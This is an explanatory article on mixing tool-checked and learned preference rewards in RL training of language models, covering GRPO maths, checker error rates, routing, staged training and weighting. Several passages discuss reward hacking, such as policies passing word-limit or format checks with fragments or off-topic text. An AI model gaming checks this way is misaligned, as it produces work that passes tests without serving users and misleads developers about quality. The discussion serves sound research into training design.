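# Mixing tool-checked rewards with learned preference rewards in one training pipeline

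## What are tool-checked and learned rewards, and why combine them?

Developers usually finish training a language model with a stage of reinforcement learning. The model, called the policy in this setting, writes answers to prompts. A procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely. The policy learns only through this number during the stage, so what it learns depends heavily on the procedure that produces the reward.

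A checked reward comes from a program or tool, such as a script that compares a final answer with the known one, a suite of unit tests, a word counter, or a search that looks up a claimed fact. A learned reward comes from a second model that judges quality, including qualities that no program can measure, such as clarity or style. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned reward fitted to human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that dates only from 2024, uses checked rewards. In his 2026 lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Nathan Lambert describes current training as a mix of rewards and calls the clean distinction "pedagogical, but in practice rare". Textbooks keep the two apart because that makes them easier to explain.

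### How each reward scores an answer

In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert compares two prompts. The first asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics, which has no definitive answer to compare against, so its clarity and completeness are a matter of judgement. The second asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A simple pattern match extracts the final number from the response, and the reward is 1 if that number is 77. For code, he uses a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, with three assertions about its output. The reward is usually 1 if all the assertions hold and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit for each test passed.

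In its simplest form, then, a checked reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

$$R_{\text{check}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes the check for } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Giving a reward of 1 for a pass is a convention. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced RLVR, used 10, a value taken from pilot experiments and not tuned further. It trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program could test. The size of the reward matters once it is combined with another term, such as a learned score or the KL penalty, which lowers the total as the policy moves away from a reference model (normally the model as it stood before this stage).

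A learned reward starts from comparisons. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers then fit a model *r* that gives every response a score. The standard way to fit it rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, give the loss in its usual form:

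$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The sigmoid function turns the gap between their scores into a probability that the chosen response is preferred. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is two points ahead, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it is two points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the loss by raising the scores of responses the annotators preferred relative to those they rejected.

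The formula uses only the gap between learned scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt would not change the loss. A learned score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, whereas a checked score of 1 means that the response passed. This matters when someone wants to add learned and checked scores together, or to pick a cut-off above which a learned score counts as "good".

For the learned reward, some developers replace a scalar model of this kind with a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before it gives a score. Other developers prompt a general-purpose model to act as judge.

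### The training loop

Several algorithms can train a policy on these rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) comes up most often in work on mixed rewards, and its loop runs as follows.

1. Take a prompt and sample several responses from the current policy. Each response is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group, commonly of 8 or 16.
2. Score every rollout, with a check, a learned model or some mixture.
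3. Convert the scores into advantages. An advantage says how strongly the update should make a rollout more likely (if positive) or less likely (if negative).
4. Update the policy accordingly, then go back to the first step with the changed policy.

The conversion in step 3 is where GRPO gets its name. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward a response should get, and uses the prediction as a baseline. GRPO does without that network and compares each rollout with its own group:

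$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout *i*, $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass a check. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Every token in a rollout then carries that rollout's advantage.

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because the advantage is "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers". The scale of the rewards therefore has almost no effect on the advantages. If half the rollouts in a group score 0.50 and half score 0.51, their advantages are almost exactly the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. This is harmless with a tool-checked reward,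 but with a learned reward, a group of nearly equal responses can produce a full-sized update from differences that may be noise.

A clipping rule limits how far one update can shift a token's probability, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts over the whole run. According to Lambert, developers usually set the KL penalty to zero for single-turn maths training on checked rewards because they consider these rewards less prone to over-optimization, but they have started using it again in longer training runs with tools.

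### Groups with nothing to compare

If every rollout in a group passes, or every rollout fails, each reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, consider a model that tries one maths problem eight times. If all eight attempts are wrong, there is no success to imitate, and if all eight are right, there is no failure to move away from. They also prove that, for pass/fail rewards, the update for a prompt equals the average direction that favours passing attempts over failing ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That multiplier is 0.5 when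 four of eight attempts pass, 0.33 when one passes, and zero when all pass or all fail.

If a policy solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* rollouts is unanimous (all correct or all incorrect) with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For eight rollouts, that is less than 1% on a problem the policy solves half the time and 66% on one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, instead took measurements from the logs of one ordinary GRPO training run on competition maths, also with groups of eight. The reward had no variance in 58.77% of the 16,882 steps, and the share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it. This is one run on one dataset, and the share will depend on how well the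 problems match the model's ability.

This is one argument for adding a learned reward, since a continuous score will nearly always differ between rollouts that a check marks alike. Lambert lists two simpler fixes: keeping only prompts that the policy solves roughly 20–80% of the time, or dropping unanimous groups and refilling the batch with other prompts. Either may be enough for pure maths. But when all eight rollouts pass, the only thing left to teach on that prompt is which of them are better written, and dropping the group loses the chance to teach it.

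### How often each source is wrong

A second argument concerns errors. Tao and colleagues, whose paper proposes a combined reward called HERO, first compared several scorers on 250 maths problems with answers that are hard to verify automatically. Half came mostly from Olympiads and had complicated answer formats. Human experts had judged the other half difficult, and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved them less than 5% of the time. Three language models answered each problem once, giving 750 responses.

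Recall is the share of correct responses that a scorer accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, gives a score instead of a yes or no, so the researchers counted any response above a chosen score as accepted.

| Scorer | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule (math_reward in the verl training library) | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
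| Better rule (math_verify in verl) | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Standalone Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Generative model that verifies answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| Maths reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Maths reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| Maths reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 74.9% |
| Maths reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

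The rates imply that about 386 of the 750 responses were correct. The strict rule accepted 39 of these and one wrong response. The better rule accepted 264 correct responses and no wrong ones. The reward model at threshold 1 accepted 354 correct responses and about 169 wrong ones.

The rules almost never reward a mistake but miss many right answers, and the reward model does the reverse. Tao and colleagues cite this as the reason to combine them, but the table only partly supports that. The gap between the two rules inside verl is bigger than most other gaps in the table, which suggests that a team with a poor checker should fix it first. At threshold 7, the reward model also rewards more mistakes and misses more right answers than the better rule.

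The table also doesn't measure what GRPO needs. It applies a single threshold to all problems, which works well only if a score of 3 means the same thing on every prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss gives no reason to expect that. GRPO only compares rollouts for the same prompt. A reward model could do badly with a single threshold and still rank eight answers to one problem well, but the table doesn't show whether it does. AceMath-7B-RM is also a maths model, and developers train most such models on problems with checkable answers, so its error rates don't indicate how reliably a different reward model judges helpfulness or prose.

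A checker's error can make training strongly penalize a correct answer. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight correct rollouts in which the checker wrongly fails one. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.47, and the other seven get +0.35 each (calculated with the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one in the formula above). If the checker flips verdicts at random 5% of the time, it will wrongly fail some but not all of the rollouts in 34% of all-correct groups of eight.

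Rule-based checkers, though, tend to fail on particular things, such as an answer written as a list where the reference has a set, so random flips are only a convenient assumption. If all eight rollouts use the rejected form, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from eight correct answers. If only some use it, the policy presumably learns to write answers in the form the parser accepts, which may be acceptable for maths.

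### What a check leaves out

The problems so far occur when a check gives the wrong result for what it tests. Even a perfect check raises a different problem, which matters most for mixed rewards.

A program can check the instruction "write a summary within 300 words" without error, so its recall on that constraint is 100% and its false-positive rate is zero. Suppose the policy produces eight responses. One is a faithful, well-organized summary of 310 words. The other seven are under the limit, and they include a twelve-word fragment, a copy of the article's opening paragraph and a fluent account of some other article. The program passes those seven and fails the good summary, so the GRPO formula gives the good summary −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. A faulty checker produced the same pattern in the maths example. Here the checker measured length correctly, but length doesn't show whether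 the text is a summary of anything.

Real pipelines use checks of this kind. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), the report on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, shows the input to its instruction checker for a prompt that asks for tips on managing stress during a pandemic, with at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The input contains the prompt text, the names of two constraints, and their settings: three bullets and "less than" 100 words. The checker returns true or false for each constraint, and the reward is 1 only if the response satisfies all of them. Neither constraint concerns the topic, so three short bullets about gardening would satisfy both.

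*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) divides the task into constraint satisfaction, which the program measures, and response quality, meaning a substantive answer to the request. Popular instruction-following benchmarks score only constraint satisfaction, according to the paper. A team that trains on such checks and evaluates on such benchmarks would see its scores rise and get no warning if the writing got worse, as it did in some of the experiments on word limits and similar constraints.

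In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) compared several models trained for mathematical reasoning with models of similar size that they had trained on everyday user requests, using a preference-based reward model. The preference-trained models were ahead by 10 to 25 points on average on chat and creative-writing benchmarks. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because the prompts also differed and some of the maths models learned by imitating a stronger model's outputs. The comparison shows that skill at checkable problems does not carry over to open-ended ones by itself, but it was not designed to test whether checked rewards actively damage open-ended skill.

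There is also evidence against combining the two rewards. *Tulu 3*, which introduced RLVR, tried adding reward-model scores to the checked reward while training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The check alone did better and gave less noisy results, so the paper advised against using the scores. That makes sense for GSM8K, where the final number is nearly all anyone wants from the response and the learned score adds little except its errors. Lambert says that most developers who train on maths and code still leave the learned reward out. The case for combining the rewards is stronger when the check misses more of what makes a response good, as with a summary that has a word limit, where checking the length misses nearly all of it.

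Developers can combine the two signals in three basic ways. Routing picks the reward source by prompt or task. For example, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training used rules to score reasoning tasks and preference models to reward helpfulness and safety. Weighting scores the same response with both sources, multiplies each score by a chosen factor and adds the results. Gating uses one reward to determine whether, or within what range, another one counts. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), for instance, the developers penalized responses that passed the check but fell below a reward-model threshold set separately for each prompt.

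## How are prompts and training stages divided between the two?

Routing is the simplest of these arrangements to build because each response needs only one score. A label on the prompt determines which reward source provides it.

1. Take a batch with several kinds of prompt in it, say competition maths, programming problems and everyday requests. Each prompt carries its label and whatever its scorer needs, such as a known answer, a set of tests or a reference response.
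2. Sample a group of rollouts for each prompt from the current policy.
3. Send each group to the scorer that the label names. An answer matcher scores the maths, a test runner scores the code, and a reward model scores the replies to everyday requests.
4. Put the scores on a common scale.
5. Turn them into advantages and update the policy once on the whole batch.

Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, write the third step as a rule with two cases:

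$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{rule}} & \text{if the response is verifiable}\\ R_{\text{RM}} & \text{if the response is open-ended.}\end{cases}$$

The HARMO system trains models that read images as well as text. A rule scores the answer to a geometry question with a numerical solution, and a reward model scores the answer to an open-ended question about a photograph. Developers who train on curated datasets can sort prompts this way with little effort, because they know that every question in a geometry collection has a reference answer. Prompts from real users need a classifier to sort them, and it will sometimes be wrong.

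### Putting the scores on one scale

GRPO's division by the standard deviation handles the fourth step, but it also makes trivial gaps between learned scores as large as meaningful ones.

Gulhane and Indurthi subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing makes each prompt's weight depend on how much its rewards vary. Suppose four of eight rollouts pass a maths check, while a reward model gives four replies to a chat prompt 2.1 and the other four 2.3. GRPO would give both groups advantages of +1 and −1. Without the division, the maths advantages are ±0.5 and the chat advantages ±0.1. That looks more sensible here, but someone now has to match the reward scales by hand, because a reward model that gave half the replies −4 and half +4 would produce advantages eight times as large as those from the maths check.

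Unbounded scores also cause smaller problems. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* report, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) wanted to penalize responses that mixed other languages into an English conversation. Their reward model might score other responses below any fixed number they chose, so they gave the mixed-language responses the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

Another solution is to have the learned model output a probability, which is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the result of a pass/fail check. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report by the developer StepFun, describes such a system.

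### What developers have disclosed

StepFun separates prompts with verifiable rewards from prompts without them when training its model, which has 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active per token. Rule-based checkers score logic, instruction following and code. For science and maths prompts, a second model verifies the answer. In a test over 450 training steps, this beat a standard rule-based maths checker by 2.0% on average.

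For prompts with no checkable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response and estimates how likely it is to win, and this estimate becomes the reward. The reward model lowers its confidence in overly long responses, and a response with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or the wrong language gets zero. To discourage bad reasoning, StepFun uses another verifier, MetaRM, which cuts the reward model's training reward when it picks the right response for a faulty reason. Over 200 steps, the reward model trained with MetaRM did 0.5% to 3% better on every benchmark than the one trained without it.

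Research tasks have their own scorers. A language model scores search tasks by matching the entities in the answer. For long research reports, a model judge decides whether the report satisfies, partly satisfies or fails each item in a rubric. StepFun found that the "partly satisfies" verdicts often differed from experts' judgments, so it converts the three verdicts into two reward values.

StepFun divides tasks by whether they have a right answer, which doesn't exactly match the division between tasks scored by programs and tasks scored by learned models. The same is true at NVIDIA, where the software-repair stage of *Nemotron-Cascade* rewards most patches with the probability that a 72-billion-parameter model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the patch is equivalent to the human fix. Running real tests for every patch requires large numbers of software containers, which had limited earlier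 projects to about 10,000 training examples. A pipeline that its developers describe as trained on "verifiable" tasks may therefore still rely on a learned model to judge whether some answers are correct.

As for what routing achieves, HARMO offers a direct comparison. Gulhane and Indurthi trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 21,192 questions, of which 16,192 had verifiable answers and 5,000 were open-ended. These are the averages over three visual maths benchmarks, calculated from scores that the paper averages over three training runs:

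| Reward used in training | Average maths score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.3 |
| Reward model for every prompt | 42.3 |
| Rules for verifiable prompts, text similarity for the rest | 43.8 |
| Rules for verifiable prompts, reward model for the rest | 45.1 |

The last run also had a small reward for correct formatting. Without it, the average was 44.4, still two points better than using the reward model everywhere. The run in the third row used a very crude reward for open-ended prompts, in which a 22-million-parameter embedding model measured the response's similarity to a reference answer. That run still got most of the improvement, which suggests that most of the gain in maths came from using rules to score it.

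These results don't show that routing improved open-ended answers, because nearly all the benchmarks have definite answers. DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, comes closest to a test because its questions were treated as open-ended in the training data. After full HARMO training, the DocVQA score fell slightly, from 92.6 to 91.9 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 94.7 to 94.5 for a larger one. However, DocVQA has little to do with prose quality.

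### What a single route misses

When only a checker scores the responses to a prompt, the model gets no signal about anything the checker doesn't measure. Gulhane and Indurthi saw a mild version of this problem. As the accuracy reward rose during training, responses got steadily shorter, and many were incomplete. They added a length penalty on wrong answers. If the shortest correct response in a group has 200 tokens and a wrong one has 120, the wrong one loses an amount based on the 80-token gap, up to a cap. The penalty stopped the shortening and raised the score on one maths benchmark from 41.9 to 44.5, but lowered it on another from 25.9 to 24.1. It still doesn't reward good explanations, and a correct answer with no explanation loses nothing.

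Wang and colleagues removed maths and competitive programming prompts from the stage that used a reward model, because a reward model judges such answers less reliably than a checker does. In early experiments, they had left maths prompts in that stage, and the score on AIME 2025, a competition maths test, dropped by 2%.

This division leaves some prompts out of both stages. Wang and colleagues also dropped proofs from their maths stage because no simple rule can verify them, and true/false questions because a policy can guess the answer. Proofs were too mathematical for the reward model as well, so the policy got no practice on them in either stage.

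### RewardAgent: choosing checks for each instruction

Many requests have a checkable part and an uncheckable part, and a single label fits them badly. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system called RewardAgent that always keeps the preference score and routes only the checks. Its reward is

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)+\sum_{i\in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

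where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, $A_x$ is the set of checks chosen for instruction *x*, and $a_i$ is the result of check *i*. All the weights are 1. The formula combines routing with weighting, since the instruction determines which terms appear in the sum.

A language model does the routing. It reads the instruction together with a short description of each available check and picks the ones that apply. There are two:

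- **The factuality check** compares a pair of responses. It lists the claims on which they differ, writes search queries about those differences, gathers evidence and marks each response. Checking only the differences takes far fewer searches than checking every claim.
- **The constraint check** extracts requirements such as a word limit from the instruction, writes a Python script to test each one, repairs any script that crashes, and runs them. The score is the share of constraints that the response meets.

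Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on pairs of responses where one is known to be better, so guessing would score 50%. The reward model alone, ArmoRM, averaged 56.5% over three benchmarks, and RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini running its checks averaged 72.5%. The largest gain was on the hard setting of RM-Bench, where accuracy rose from 34.6% with ArmoRM to 60.2% with RewardAgent. ArmoRM's result there is well below chance, which suggests that something other than correctness was driving its scores. Peng and colleagues attribute it to reward models' tendency to score long, well-styled responses higher.

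The version that scored 72.5% used GPT-4o mini's own knowledge, not a search engine, as evidence for the factuality check. Connecting it to Google lowered the average to 70.3%, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant material. The paper's best factuality check therefore relied on one language model's opinion. When the researchers replaced its careful procedure with a single request to score the response, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 54.0%.

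The researchers also measured how much wrong labels hurt performance. In an "oracle" setting, they chose the appropriate check for each benchmark themselves.

| Model running the router and checks | Benchmark | Own routing | Oracle routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | RM-Bench | 73.1% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | JudgeBench | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Constraint pairs | 75.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama3-8B | RM-Bench | 66.4% | 79.5% |
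| Llama3-8B | JudgeBench | 52.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama3-8B | Constraint pairs | 66.9% | 68.5% |

Imperfect routing lowers scores by two to four points with GPT-4o mini. With the smaller Llama model, it lowers them by 13 points on RM-Bench and 20 on JudgeBench, where nearly all the benefit of the factuality check disappears. A team that uses a small, cheap model to label its prompts could lose more from routing errors than it would gain from a better checker.

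Peng and colleagues tested whether better reward scores produce better models by using RewardAgent to pick the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Before this training, the policy scored 54.8 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Training on RewardAgent's pairs raised the score to 55.3, while training on pairs chosen by ArmoRM alone lowered it to 51.6. On IFEval, which tests instructions with constraints that a program can check, the policy scored 58.2 with RewardAgent's pairs and 52.7 with ArmoRM's. On MT-Bench, where a model judges conversation, the scores were almost the same, at 6.1 with RewardAgent's pairs and 6.0 with ArmoRM's.

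In this experiment, training on the checks improved what they measured without visibly reducing chat quality. But this was a mild test, because DPO uses the reward only once, on a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning gives the policy thousands of chances to find a response that satisfies a check and nothing else.

### The prompt mix as a weight

In a routed pipeline, the number of prompts on each route sets the balance between the two rewards, much as an explicit weighting factor would. In HARMO's data, 76% of the prompts went to rules. StepFun samples 256 prompts with 16 responses each for reasoning, 512 with 8 each for human preference, and 128 with 8 each for tool use. If these share one update, preference tasks make up 57% of the prompts but only 44% of the responses. Averaging over tokens would shift the balance further towards reasoning, where responses tend to be long.

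Unanimous groups, in which every response gets the same reward, also change the mix. In the maths run that Yu and colleagues logged, about 59% of steps had no variance in the reward. If the same share of maths groups were unanimous in a batch of 100 maths prompts and 100 chat prompts, only 41 maths groups would influence the policy. Nearly all the chat groups would, because learned scores are rarely identical. The effective mix would be about 71% chat, and the chat share would grow as the policy got better at the maths.

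Filtering the problems reduces the effect. After each pass through their maths data, Wang and colleagues removed problems that the policy had always solved or never solved, then put back a random 1% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. About 90% of the remaining samples gave a usable signal. Still, the proportions in the dataset can be misleading, so the groups that produce an update are a better guide to how much each reward counts.

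### Why train in stages?

Training can also use the two rewards in separate stages. Tulu 3 started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses, then moved to preference tuning and finished with training on tool-checked rewards. Wang and colleagues used a longer sequence for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters. After SFT, they ran RLHF with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, followed by separate stages for verifiable instructions, maths, competitive programming and software repair.

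They argue for separate stages partly on engineering grounds. A rule can check a maths answer almost instantly, but running the tests for one batch of code took 1,172 seconds, or 416 after they made the process asynchronous. In a mixed batch, training on the maths would be delayed until the code tests finished. The limit on response length also differed, at 12,000 tokens in RLHF, up to 40,000 in maths and up to 48,000 in code.

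Separate stages also make it easier to tune small settings that turn out to matter. In the maths stage, a response that mixed languages got −1. The same penalty hurt the code stage, and the GRPO formula shows how it could. Suppose that six of eight rollouts are wrong and get 0, and the other two mix languages and get −1. The six wrong programs then have an advantage of +0.58 each, so the update makes wrong programs more likely. Wang and colleagues changed the penalty to 0, which leaves such a group with no effect. (A joint pipeline could set a different penalty for each route too, so this is a convenience of stages more than an argument for them.)

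RLHF came first because the SFT models were repetitive and long-winded. On AIME problems, 15–20% of their responses reached the 32,000-token limit before they were finished. RLHF made responses shorter and cleaner, which left more room for useful reasoning. An early version of the pipeline ran maths and code first, but Wang and colleagues found that maths training had a better starting point and needed fewer steps when it followed RLHF. Putting the instruction stage before RLHF gave "much worse results".

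Training in stages risks catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task overwrites an old skill. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is less prone to this than SFT. The policy trains on its own responses, so its useful old behaviours keep appearing in the data. The rewards of different stages also overlap, since less rambling helps in both chat and maths. They expect problems mainly where two rewards conflict on similar prompts.

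During a maths stage, however, the policy answers no chat prompts, so nothing in the reward holds its chat behaviour in place. That behaviour survives only if the maths updates happen to leave it alone. The scores after each stage are better evidence than the argument. These are for the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a reasoning step:

| Benchmark | SFT | RLHF | Instructions | Maths | Code | Software repair |
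|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (chat, scored by a model judge) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval (constraints, scored by a program) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

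The tool-checked stages kept most of the chat improvement from RLHF. The final ArenaHard score was 2.2 points below its peak in this model, and 4.1 and 3.6 points below in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models that always reason first. In all three, the largest drop came in the instruction stage, even though Wang and colleagues had tried to protect chat quality, partly with a combined reward for the two reasoning-only models. The maths stage lowered the score slightly in all three models, and the code stage raised it slightly. The researchers attributed most such differences to evaluation noise and the choice of checkpoint.

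The biggest drop in the table, however, came from RLHF, which lowered the IFEval score by more than 20 points because the reward model gave higher scores to qualities that can conflict with strict constraints. The instruction stage then raised the score above its level before RLHF.

RLHF also raised the programming score by 10.5 points, even though the stage used no programming prompts. It is unclear how much of that gain came from learned preferences. Responses that hit the 12,000-token limit usually scored badly, so the stage also trained the policy to finish sooner, and a length penalty alone might have produced part of the gain.

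### The second Nemotron-Cascade reverses the order

NVIDIA's next recipe, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), came three months later and contradicts the first on a central point by putting the instruction stage before RLHF. The full order for its 30-billion-parameter model is instructions, a mixed stage, distillation, RLHF, long documents, code and software engineering.

They reason that instruction training harms chat quality, while their new form of RLHF barely affects instruction following. They therefore train instruction following first and use RLHF afterwards to restore chat quality. This order also let them run the instruction stage using only checks, without a reward model. On IFBench, a harder test of verifiable constraints, they report 83.1% after instruction training and 82.9% for the finished model, so the later stages seem to have preserved that skill.

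RLHF lowered the score on a constraint benchmark by 20 points in the first project and by almost nothing in the second. The second project used a generative reward model that compares responses in pairs, while the first used a scalar one. The second also added a KL penalty and ran RLHF for about 30 steps, compared with about 800 in the first. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and a short stage with a KL penalty has less opportunity to do damage. Yang and colleagues conclude that no order is right for every model, which fits the evidence better than a general rule that preferences should come first or last.

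Their mixed stage combined multiple-choice science questions (55%), tool use (30%) and structured output (15%). They saw no losses from training on these together. But when they mixed other domains into the long-document stage, unrelated benchmarks got worse, so they kept that stage separate.

### Distilling and merging specialists

Yang and colleagues ordered the stages carefully, but some skills still got worse during training. Some stages with tool-checked rewards shortened the model's reasoning and hurt its maths, and RLHF could weaken instruction following. To recover these skills, they added a stage called multi-domain on-policy distillation, in which earlier checkpoints of the same model act as teachers. The maths teacher was the original SFT model, another came from RLHF, and a third came from the instruction and mixed stages.

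The student writes a response, and the prompt's domain determines which teacher assesses it. Each token gets its own advantage:

$$a_t=\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y_t$ after the text so far. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is −1.39. This is still routing, but with teachers in place of reward sources, and all the advantages are differences in log-probability, so the problem of matching a pass/fail check to a preference score goes away.

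Distillation also took fewer steps than RLHF. On the creative-writing part of ArenaHard's second version, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 40.6 to 71.0, while RLHF needed 160 steps to reach 71.2. On the harder technical prompts, distillation reached 85.5 and RLHF 80.7. The step counts leave out the training of the RLHF teacher, so distillation is an efficient way to recover or combine skills that models have already learned in earlier runs.

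StepFun uses specialist models more heavily. According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, it trains separate specialists for maths, code, human preference and other domains, and trains a single student model on their responses after filtering out bad ones. It then applies reinforcement learning to the student.

The most direct comparison between joint and separate training is *To Mix or To Merge* (2026). According to its survey, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 train on several domains together, while GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash train specialists and then merge them. The experiment started from one 4-billion-parameter model and covered maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. One run mixed all five domains for 1,000 steps. Five other runs each trained a specialist in one domain for 400 steps, and the researchers then combined the specialists by merging their parameters or by distillation.

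| Method | Average over nine benchmarks | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed training | 61.2 | 10,051 |
| Specialists, then on-policy distillation | 61.6 | 17,230 |
| Specialists, then the best parameter merge | 61.0 | 15,779 |
| Specialists, then simple parameter averaging | 53.7 | 15,779 |

Mixed training did about as well as the best alternatives and used 58% as much compute as distillation. It scored 4.15 points higher when each specialist was trained for only 200 steps, which roughly matched the training steps in the mixed run. Training in one domain mostly improved results in the others. For example, training on instructions alone raised the AIME 2024 score from 56.0 to 67.8. However, the coding specialist beat the mixed model on both programming benchmarks, and the paper reports that mixed training badly weakened the model's ability to verify the steps of its own reasoning.

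These results are a good reason to train checked domains together, at least in small models. They are much weaker evidence about mixing checked and learned rewards, because all five domains used checked rewards and none of the nine benchmarks measured chat or writing. The experiment also didn't test the conflict between constraint checks and preference scores, which caused both NVIDIA teams the most trouble.

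## What happens when the two rewards are added together?

Routing gives each response one score. Weighting gives it two and adds them, each multiplied by its weight:

$$R_i=w_c\,c_i+w_s\,s_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the result of the check for rollout *i* and $s_i$ is its learned score. Both weights can be set to 1, as RewardAgent does with all its terms. In GRPO, equal weights usually don't give the two rewards equal influence, because the optimizer then standardizes the sum within each group, and that step changes how much each reward counts.

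### What the weights really do

Let $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviations of the check and the learned score within one group, and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of their weighted sum. Let $z_{c,i}$ and $z_{s,i}$ be the two scores of rollout *i* after standardizing each one separately (subtract its group mean, divide by its own deviation). The GRPO advantage then splits exactly into two parts:

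$$A_i=\frac{w_c\sigma_c}{\sigma_R}\,z_{c,i}+\frac{w_s\sigma_s}{\sigma_R}\,z_{s,i}$$

Both parts have the same denominator, so the check and the learned score count in the ratio $w_c\sigma_c$ to $w_s\sigma_s$. Each reward's real weight is its chosen weight multiplied by $\sigma$, which measures how much the reward varies among the rollouts for that prompt. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive this in an appendix to *AeSlides*, their work on slide layout, and Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the same result in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*. The result follows from algebra alone, so it holds whatever the rewards measure.

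For a pass/fail check, the deviation depends only on the share *p* of rollouts that pass:

$$\sigma_c=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This is largest, at 0.5, when half the group passes, and zero in a unanimous group.

In an example with four rollouts and both weights set to 1, the standard deviation is about 0.304 for the learned scores and 0.5 for the tool check, so the check has about 1.6 times as much influence on the summed reward.

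| Rollout | Check | Learned score | Part from check | Part from learned score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | +0.80 | +0.56 | +1.36 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | +0.80 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | −0.80 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
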